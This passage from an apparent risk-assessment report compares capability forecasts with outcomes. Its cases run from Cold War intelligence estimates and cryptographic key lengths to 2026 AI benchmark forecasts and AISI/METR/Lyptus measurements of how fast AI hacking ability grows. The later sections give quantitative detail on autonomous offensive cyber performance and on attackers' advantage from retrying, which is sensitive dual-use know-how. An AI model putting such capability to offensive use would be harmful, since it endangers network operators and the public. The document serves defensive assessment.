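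Soviet scientists knew that an atomic bomb would work because the United States had demonstrated it in 1945. The analysts lacked direct evidence of how far the Soviet programme had got, but they had some good clues. A chemical plant in East Germany was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of exceptionally pure calcium a month, when the whole United States produced three to five tons a year. The calcium was suitable for extracting uranium metal from ore, and there was no other plausible use for so much of it. The analysts calculated that it was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month.

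But prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had very little usable uranium ore. The analysts assumed the surveys had found all the ore there was, and concluded that the Soviets could not be producing uranium on that scale. In fact, Soviet miners were working deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know about.

The analysts also used the American project as a timetable. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to their first bomb test, so the analysts counted 31 months forward from June 1947 and arrived at January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit".

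The pace that the analysts borrowed from the American experience was almost exactly right, although Steury considers that experience a poor guide to Soviet progress. The first Soviet reactor started in December 1946, and adding the American interval of 31 months gives July 1949, only weeks before the test. The analysts had the starting date wrong by about six months, and they then moved their main estimate more than three years later, largely because of the supposed shortage of ore.

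### The missile gap

A decade later, American analysts made the opposite mistake. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States. By the 1960 presidential campaign, the American press was crediting the Soviets with hundreds of launchers, according to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a declassified National Security Agency (NSA) recollection.

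The tests had demonstrated that the missile worked but not how many the Soviets had deployed, and American intelligence had very little other evidence. A *National Intelligence Estimate* written after November 1959 states that its judgement rested partly on calculations of how many missiles the Soviets would need for various strategic purposes. In effect, the analysts assumed that Soviet factories were producing the number they thought a sensible Soviet planner would want. Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake by boasting about their missiles.

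In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 operational Soviet missiles, as Gresham recounts in a history magazine. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, credit the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites with the breakthrough in intelligence that followed. Later in 1961 the intelligence agencies' new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, cut the number to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the missile gap turned out to be in America's favour.

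The analysts had wrongly inferred that a country able to build the missile would quickly build many. They now thought Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of the first model, which was large and awkward, and wait for a better one.

The agencies still needed to forecast once they had a reliable count. The same document predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and a later estimate put the number for mid-1964 at 205 to 235. A planner who assumed in 1961 that the Soviets would keep only the 10 to 25 launchers they already had would have been too low by a factor of about ten within three years. The US Air Force erred in the other direction when it rejected the lower count and predicted about 250 launchers by mid-1963, more than the later estimate gave even for mid-1964.

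The agencies had also been much better at estimating medium-range missiles, most of which could reach Europe but not America. Their earlier figure was about the same as the 250 to 300 launchers in the new estimate, but few people remember this because correct estimates rarely cause scandals.

### Iraq in 1991 and 2002

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western governments knew that Iraq had used chemical weapons and wanted nuclear ones. Most of their analysts thought an Iraqi atomic bomb was many years away. After the war, United Nations inspectors discovered a much larger and more advanced nuclear programme than those analysts had expected.

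Part of Iraq's uranium enrichment programme used calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned as inefficient. Foreign analysts had assumed that Iraq would choose the technology they would have chosen, so they mostly watched for attempts to buy more modern equipment and missed a programme built around an old method that Iraq could largely develop for itself.

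In October 2002 American intelligence made the opposite error and overestimated a threat. A National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which the American government sent to look for the weapons, found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991.

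Iraq had possessed weapons in the past and had a long record of deceiving inspectors. But the inspectors had left in 1998, and American analysts had little good evidence from after that date. They inferred that the old programmes had survived, and that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, when it wanted them for conventional rockets. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that having underestimated Iraq before had made the analysts anxious not to be fooled again.

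The 2002 failure was partly due to anchoring. A forecast that assumes no change will overestimate a capability that has disappeared since it was last observed. AI capabilities as a whole are unlikely to disappear, because developers do not usually forget how to build good models, but a particular group of criminals could lose a capability if they lose access to a good model.

Satellite photographs in 2002 showed more lorries at suspected chemical weapons sites, which analysts took as a sign of growing activity. The commission found that the agencies had also started photographing those sites more often, which could explain much of the increase. AISI's larger token budgets can mislead AI testers in the same way.

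### Measured trends and unobserved programmes

In the Soviet and Iraqi cases, the largest errors concerned the starting level for a forecast, or whether a programme existed at all, rather than the rate of change. Analysts had no reliable yearly count of Soviet missiles or Iraqi weapons to extrapolate from. They had scattered observations and filled the gaps with assumptions about geology, strategy or intentions.

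These cases are weak evidence against extrapolating test scores that anyone can check, but much stronger evidence against treating a guess about a secret programme as a measurement. An AI assessor may have to both extrapolate scores and estimate hidden capabilities in the same report. The scores of released models form a measured series, but outsiders cannot measure a foreign laboratory's unreleased model or a criminal group's private tools in the same way. Forecasts about those need a wider range, and the assessor should keep them separate from forecasts about released models.

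Two of the estimates were too low and two were too high. They shouldn't be used to calculate an error rate, since people study these cases because they were failures. They also give no reason to think that refusing to infer anything is safer. An assessor who counted only demonstrated Soviet bombs would have reported none on 28 August 1949, the day before the first Soviet test.

### Factoring RSA-129

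Cryptographers have to allow for attacks that nobody has demonstrated, because a cipher may need to protect a message for decades. An eavesdropper can record the message today and decrypt it once a good enough method becomes available.

RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. In August 1977, *Scientific American* challenged readers to break a message protected by a 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129. Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. In April 1994, a team of researchers and about 600 volunteers, connected through the internet, factored RSA-129 after eight months of work.

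People often tell this story as a warning against ignoring technological progress. But most of the error seems to have had another cause. In early 1978 Rivest and his two co-inventors published a formula for the number of steps that the fastest factoring method they knew would take. For a number n, it is approximately

exp(√(ln n × ln ln n))

For a 129-digit number, this gives about 7 × 10¹⁷ steps, or 23,000 years on a computer that performs a million steps a second. For 125 digits it gives about 11,000 years, less than a trillionth of the magazine's estimate. A better calculation would therefore have removed most of the error without any forecasting.

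The 1994 team used roughly 5,000 years of computing at a million instructions a second. That was within a factor of five of the number of steps the inventors' formula implied, though an instruction is not quite the same as a step. The main change was in how much computing people could use.

Forecasters could have predicted much of that change. If computer speeds doubled every two years, they would increase about 360-fold between 1977 and 1994, cutting a 23,000-year computation to 64 years. Three hundred such machines working together could finish in less than three months. It would have been harder to predict that hundreds of strangers would lend their computers to the project.

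### Choosing keys for future computers

By the 1990s cryptographers were allowing for this kind of growth in their recommendations. In 1996 seven of them, including Rivest, published advice on key lengths for ordinary ciphers, where an attacker's most obvious option is to try every key. They recommended at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 bits for information that had to stay secret for 20 years.

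Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so it cancels out one doubling in the attacker's computing power. If that power doubles every 18 months, it doubles about 13 times in 20 years. The recommended 15 extra bits covered those doublings with a small margin. The cryptographers calculated the size of this safety buffer from the growth rate and the length of time it had to last.

The American standards agency, NIST, later similarly stopped approving 1,024-bit RSA keys for government use after 2013, when the largest RSA number anyone had publicly factored had 768 bits. If the agency had considered only demonstrated attacks, it would have kept approving the keys.

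The accuracy of such forecasts is hard to judge because an unbroken key might have been the right length or much longer than necessary. Cryptographers can accept some excess length because longer keys usually need little extra computation. A similar margin would be harder to justify for a precaution that was expensive or stopped people from doing useful work.

### Preparing for quantum computers

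In 1994, the year RSA-129 was factored, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large and reliable quantum computer would factor big numbers quickly. It would also break elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main public-key system. Nobody was close to building such a machine, but NIST started a competition for replacements in 2016 and published its first "post-quantum" standards in 2024.

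The usual argument for starting early comes from the mathematician Michele Mosca. Let x be the number of years a secret must last, y the number of years needed to replace the encryption and z the number of years until someone can break it. There is a problem if

x + y > z

If medical records must stay private for ten years and a hospital needs five years to change its systems, the hospital should start at least 15 years before the attack becomes possible. Its old encryption would still work during the last ten of those years, but any records sent with it would become readable before their ten years were up. The hospital therefore needs warning of at least the lead time, y, plus the time the records must stay private, x.

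The argument depends on an estimate of z, and governments have been shortening their estimates. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an American executive order earlier that year moved the deadline for federal systems from 2035 to 2030. Britain's NCSC also wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

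In 2026 AI became a second reason to hurry. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks that researchers found with its Claude Mythos Preview model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other worked against a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought this was an excellent time for AI to get good at breaking codes because the world was already choosing new ones.

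An assessor who wrote only about demonstrated capabilities that summer would have had to say that AI had not broken any cryptography people relied on. Less than five months later, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) gives no exact discovery dates, so the assessment may have become outdated even sooner.

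The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so patching a single program will not remove them. The two companies say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

Officials had already confirmed parts of this. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, who called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms currently in use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NSA was more urgent, telling operators of America's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to the new standards immediately. Its advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), warns that adversaries are already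 collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Changing the encryption now will not protect anything they have already copied.

The December findings do not affect the new NIST standards, but a separate result that Anthropic published on 30 November does bear on them. It concerns lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a group of outside cryptographers, explains that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. However, the group expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and nobody can guarantee that the standards will remain secure. The group recommends continuing the move to the new standards, using their highest practical security levels and combining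 schemes that rely on different mathematics.

Post-quantum planners were preparing for a code-breaking quantum computer that still hadn't arrived when a different technology exposed weaknesses in the old algorithms. Their preparations were useful anyway, because the new standards do not share those weaknesses. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. The planners had an easier job than the intelligence analysts of 2002, because they only had to claim that someone might have a code-breaking machine while the secrets still needed protecting, not that any particular country already had one.

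The two companies have moved up their deadline for replacing their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. The NCSC has kept its 2030 deadline, though Whitehouse stressed that meeting it was not optional.

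## Forecasts of AI progress and how they turned out

Since 2021, researchers have collected many dated, numerical predictions about AI, and enough of the dates have passed to score them. These predictions are closer to an AI assessor's task than old forecasts about tanks and missiles are. Most cover the next one to three years, and researchers can often check what someone assuming no change would have predicted on the same day.

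Forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress on test scores, but a forecast of no change would have been even less accurate. Predictions about AI's effects on the world have a more mixed record, and for some of them a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 people entered a tournament to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting geopolitical events. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had known answers when the organisers published a review, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

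Four of the 38 questions were about AI's performance on tests. Three covered MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

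| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One miss proves little, because unlikely things do happen. The same improvement in language models probably raised all four results, so it is safer to count them as one big surprise than as four. If they had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

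A no-change forecast would have predicted scores at their 2022 level and no medal for AI, so it would have been further off than either group's forecasts. But over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

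The pooled result is weaker support for anchoring than it appears, because it reflects the mix of questions more than AI progress. Many questions concerned rare events that did not occur, or quantities that change slowly, and a no-change rule gets those right almost automatically.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 (experts) or $4.50 (superforecasters) a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so a forecast of no progress would have been almost exactly right.

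Forecasters in an earlier contest had already greatly underestimated progress on MATH. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best score in June 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives their prediction as 12.7%, and many of them thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best score was about 7% when they started, and Google's Minerva model reached 50%. Their prediction was 37 points too low, while a forecast of no change would have been 43 points too low. MATH was new, so the forecasters had little trend to extrapolate from.

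Steinhardt also made his own forecasts for 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. The other forecasters again predicted too little progress. Two good results from one person show that the task was possible, but not that forecasters learn quickly.

### A survey about 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest invited its readers to predict where AI would be by the end of 2025, and 421 did. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. This group seemed especially likely to overestimate progress.

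Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, helped to compare the respondents' median forecasts with the outcomes. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) also gives statistical trend forecasts for three of the tests, made at about the same time. It forecasts results for January 2026 under weak and strong elicitation, and the table uses the forecasts for strong elicitation. The trend figure for revenue assumes two- to threefold growth a year, the rate many respondents said they were extrapolating.

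| Measure | Latest value at the time | Trend | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | – | 40% | 40.7% |
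| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $6.4bn | $13–19bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | – | 2% | 0.6% |

The crowd's median forecast beat a forecast of no change on all five tests, though only narrowly on SWE-bench, where it was off by 7 points and no change was off by 9. Trend forecasts, where available, also beat no change. The crowd and trend forecasts were about equally accurate on SWE-bench and Cybench, but the crowd was far more accurate on RE-Bench. The researchers who made the RE-Bench trend forecast expected models to match human experts around December 2026, and a model passed that level a year early. They had warned that their method ignored the possibility of giving models much more computing power at test time. The RE-Bench outcome covers only five of the seven tasks, so it doesn't exactly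 match the forecast question.

The forecasts depended heavily on elicitation. With weak elicitation, the trend forecast for SWE-bench was 54% instead of 87%. The 54% forecast was below the score models had already reached, and much further from the outcome than a forecast of no change. An assessor who extends a trend in poorly elicited scores can easily underestimate even what models can already do.

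Among the tests, Cybench had the least accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's review suggests two causes, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts. Some had only remarked that the test was hard, without extending the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would bring scrutiny. This second group may have understood the technology well and still predicted a low score. Assessors who rely on published results should remember that companies do have this incentive, even if it mattered less than expected in 2025.

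The trend forecast, which did not rely on a theory about company motives, was 4 points closer but still 16 points too low. The forecasters noted that testers had put far less effort into eliciting performance on Cybench than on SWE-bench. Some of the jump in 2025 may therefore have come from testers eliciting abilities that models already had.

The median FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement were too low by roughly 30%, and those who answered afterwards were too high by about 10%, so their errors partly cancelled out.

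Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. A good range is more useful to a planner than a median that happens to be right. Across the five tests, the ranges contained the answer 81% of the time on average, very close to the intended 80%, though the rate was only 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Only about a third of respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones.

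The survey also covered OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the hacking rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would do the same, but only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three rises happened, so a forecast of no change would have been wrong each time.

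### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel that surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Most of the panel's questions have not reached their deadlines, but models have already exceeded several of its median forecasts.

Benjamin Todd, a writer and one of the panellists, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

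The table combines Todd's figures with figures from two of the panel's own reports, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The time horizons come from METR, a group that tests AI models. LiveCodeBench Pro is a test made up of difficult programming problems.

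| Measure | Forecasts for the end of 2026 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon | Public 3 hours, experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5, Todd 6 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Experts 14%, Todd 23% | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath | Todd 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |

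Todd's ranking of the groups does not hold on every question. Superforecasters predicted a slightly longer time horizon than the experts did. They also expected models to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

The programming result is weaker evidence than it looks. A reader's comment under the institute's post points out that the relevant set had only 15 problems. The best models had each solved one when the panel answered, and GPT-5.2 then solved five. With so few problems, luck alone could easily move a score by 12 points in either direction. The experts' 14% amounted to about two problems. (The institute and Todd also report different scores for the end of 2025, though both are well above the forecasts.)

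Todd gives two explanations for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. Farmer and Lafond's model supports such a compromise when the record is short, but the faster trend continued, so the compromise made his forecasts less accurate. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% as equivalent to one from 2% to 4%, although on a logarithmic scale the equivalent rise is from 10% to 20%.

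Todd's FrontierMath forecast also shows how much frequent updating can help. He joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026, but the score was already 40% at the end of 2025. An assessor who used that 40% as her forecast in December would have been closer than Todd, but still 54 points too low by the following September.

The largest miss was in research mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a long-standing problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven problems with a million-dollar award each, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a Millennium-style solution a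 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between AI's performance on hard problems with known answers and its performance on work that needs new ideas. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted such results in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called that prediction "pure fantasy".

### Predictions that ran too fast

People who distrust AI forecasts are usually thinking of older examples. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists them with dates. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human general intelligence in three to eight years. At each deadline, a forecast of no change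 would have been more accurate.

None of these men was extrapolating from a series of measurements of general intelligence, because none existed. The roboticist Hans Moravec came closer to doing this in 1988, when he used the exponential growth in computing to predict computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. Computing power did keep growing, but he wrongly assumed that he knew how much of it a humanlike machine would need. An assessor makes the same kind of assumption when she uses a trend in test scores to predict when criminals will be able to carry out a particular task.

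Survey forecasts of human-level AI can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In autumn 2023, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no firm estimate.

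Some people close to the work on driverless cars expected them too early. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started a small service in Austin in 2025, with safety monitors in the cars. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but then expanded city by city. In the 2023 survey of researchers, truck driving was the only task whose expected date had moved noticeably later, according to *Thousand Authors*, a set of class slides about the survey.

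More recent claims have also failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. The misses were predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and that, by the end of 2025, it would write 90% of code, be smarter than any human and have joined the workforce as agents. The one hit was the Olympiad gold medal. Five predictions chosen for their prominence cannot give a success rate, but it is telling that the hit was a test result and at least two of the misses were about AI's role at work.

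The State of AI Report, an annual review, has a larger record of predictions, though it grades them itself. Of 69 predictions for the year ahead made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. With half credit for the partly right ones, its score is 57%. If all the predictions were of something new, always predicting no change would have scored 43%. The report's advantage over that baseline is much smaller than the one forecasters had on test scores, probably because many of its predictions concerned companies and governments.

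A forecast that overestimates the pace of progress can still be more accurate than one that assumes no change. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 about a rapid path to superhuman AI, included many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of the scenario's writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in February that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. At 75%, something the scenario placed 12 months away would take 16 months. A forecast of no change amounts to predicting a pace of 0%, so it was less accurate than the scenario.

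Whether late predictions matter depends on how far ahead the assessment looks. If company leaders' six-month predictions take up to 18 months to come true, they are nearly useless for a six-month assessment, but most of what the leaders predict would still happen within the two years covered by a longer assessment.

### Do tests improve on trend while deployment lags?

One explanation for this record is that AI abilities improve on schedule but people take much longer to put them to use. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the best-known version, which is that companies have to redesign jobs, earn customers' trust and satisfy regulators before a new ability changes much, and higher test scores don't speed up any of that.

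The missed predictions about radiologists, robotaxis and office agents fit this well, as does public concern. The median respondent in the AI Digest survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but the figure barely changed. This is the only measure in the survey's table for which a forecast of no change was more accurate than the median forecast, and the difference was large.

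Revenue, however, grew faster than forecast. The survey's median forecast for AI companies was about half the actual $30.4 billion. Respondents had seen an outdated starting value of $4.7 billion, but that explains only part of the gap. With the right starting value and the fastest growth many of them had in mind, they would still have forecast only about $19 billion. Even *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion by Todd's figures. Most forecasters also underestimated AI use at work, expecting people to use it for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual share was 5.7%.

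People paid for AI and used it sooner than forecasters expected. Large effects on employment and economic growth had not appeared by October 2026, but most forecasters had not expected them by then either.

Both can be true because revenue of $30 billion is about a tenth of one percent of the American economy, and part of it came from other countries. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, but the increase was still too small to show clearly in national statistics. A quantity can grow steeply for years before the growth is visible in a much larger total.

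"Deployment lags" is therefore too crude a rule for risk assessors. Applying it would have led them to the wrong conclusion about revenue, though the right one about public concern. Attackers may also adopt a new tool faster than hospitals or transport companies do, since they need no regulator's approval. Only records of actual attacks can show whether they have.

### What the scores leave out

All the results on test scores depend on which tests people chose to forecast. Designers usually build a new test from problems that current models fail, which leaves scores a lot of room to rise. AI companies then work on the popular tests. Epoch AI's review mentions that some employees have the job of raising the SWE-bench score. Both practices make progress on popular tests faster than progress on a random sample of useful tasks, so forecasters who underestimated those scores look worse than they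 would on a more representative set of tests.

Benchmark ceilings distort the comparison in the other direction. The FrontierMath score was 94% in September 2026, so it can rise by at most 6 points. A no-change forecast for 2027 will look very accurate on that test however much AI improves at mathematics. Wrong or badly written questions can lower the real ceiling below 100%. Estimates put these at 5% to 10% of SWE-bench, and the models Epoch AI had run by early 2026 had together solved 87% of its problems.

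One way to deal with this is to convert each score to odds, the ratio of successes to failures, which have no upper limit. For Cybench, the median forecaster expected the odds to triple during 2025, and they rose more than eightfold. For SWE-bench, starting from o3's score, forecasters also expected the odds nearly to triple, but they rose by a factor of 1.7. Hacking and software repair both involve a lot of programming, yet their odds rose by very different amounts, so even closely related abilities may need separate trends.

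A model can also score well and still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Among all 18 models, the gap between best and consistent performance ranged from 8 to 80 points. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved vision, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did with text.

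Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so their failure rates don't represent what an ordinary user would see. But even small failure rates compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time, and never notices its own mistakes, will finish a 50-step job without an error only 22% of the time. That is far too unreliable for work such as driving a truck, and it partly explains why agents with excellent test scores were slow to take over whole jobs.

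An attacker may not need a model that succeeds reliably. Someone who can easily try again needs to succeed only once. The first model to succeed on AISI's simulated company network did so in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. The chance would be lower if a failed attempt alerted the defenders or if the attacker had only one try. An assessor should therefore forecast a model's best performance where the attacker can easily retry, and its consistent performance where a single mistake would end the attack.

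## Laboratory tests of hacking ability

Hacking is easier to test safely than most dangerous abilities. A tester can set up a computer, put something on it for the model to steal and check whether the model got it. AISI has been collecting such results since 2023, which is long enough to compare how an assessor who extended the trend would have done with how one who assumed no change would have done.

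### How AISI measures time horizons

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tests models on a set of self-contained hacking tasks, each assigned a length equal to the time an expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It runs each model on all the tasks, with simple supporting software and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and then estimates the model's horizon, the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. To calculate the rate of progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date.

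AISI deliberately sets a low token limit and keeps it fixed so that old and new models face the same conditions. Without the limit, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon for them.

A model's 80% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on software tasks about as long as GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If hacking tasks are similar, an attacker who keeps retrying gains less than the average success rate suggests, because retrying only helps on tasks with mixed results.

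### Three forecasts for spring 2026

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began releasing "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed in April, and both were far above either trend.

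Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a little over six months later. A forecaster who started from Sonnet 4.5 and looked six months ahead would have got one of these answers:

| Method | Calculation | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 16 | 16 minutes |
| Doubling every 8 months | 16 × 2^(6/8) | 27 minutes |
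| Doubling every 4.7 months | 16 × 2^(6/4.7) | 39 minutes |

AISI's set includes six tasks that it estimates would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it completed the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

AISI had run out of long tasks, so it doesn't give Mythos Preview a firm horizon. If the true figure was eight hours, that would be 30 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon, or almost five doublings in six months. The faster trend predicted 1.3 doublings, the slower one 0.75 and the no-change forecast none. Extrapolation was more accurate than assuming no change, but even the faster trend predicted only about a quarter of those doublings. Extended for two years from September 2025, the faster trend gives a horizon of about nine hours, which Mythos Preview may have reached in the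 first six months.

Part of the gap arises because the forecasts start from a single model's score. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best hacking model of its time, and starting from a better one would have raised all three forecasts. But for the faster trend to reach eight hours by April, the best model of September 2025 would have needed an 80% horizon of 3.3 hours. That is hard to believe, because Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, estimated a horizon of about three hours for the leading models of February 2026, even at the easier 50% success level, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

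A forecaster could have known about the faster trend before AISI calculated its rate in February. Peters (2025) had already estimated a doubling time of about five months in June 2025, using five sets of hacking tasks. That rate gives a forecast of 37 minutes.

Six tasks is a small sample. A model that can complete only 80% of all hacking tasks of that length would still have a 26% chance of completing all six in a random selection. For a model that can complete 60% of them, the chance is about 5%. The results are therefore consistent with an 80% horizon of around eight hours, or a much longer one.

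### How well the doubling times agree

METR introduced the time-horizon method and uses it mainly for software engineering. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks. Lyptus applied the same method to hacking, with 291 tasks and the help of ten security professionals. Both report trends at a 50% success rate, but METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates, so their doubling times are reasonably comparable with AISI's.

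| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, as of November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, hacking since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, hacking since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, hacking since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR, software since 2019 | 6.5 months |
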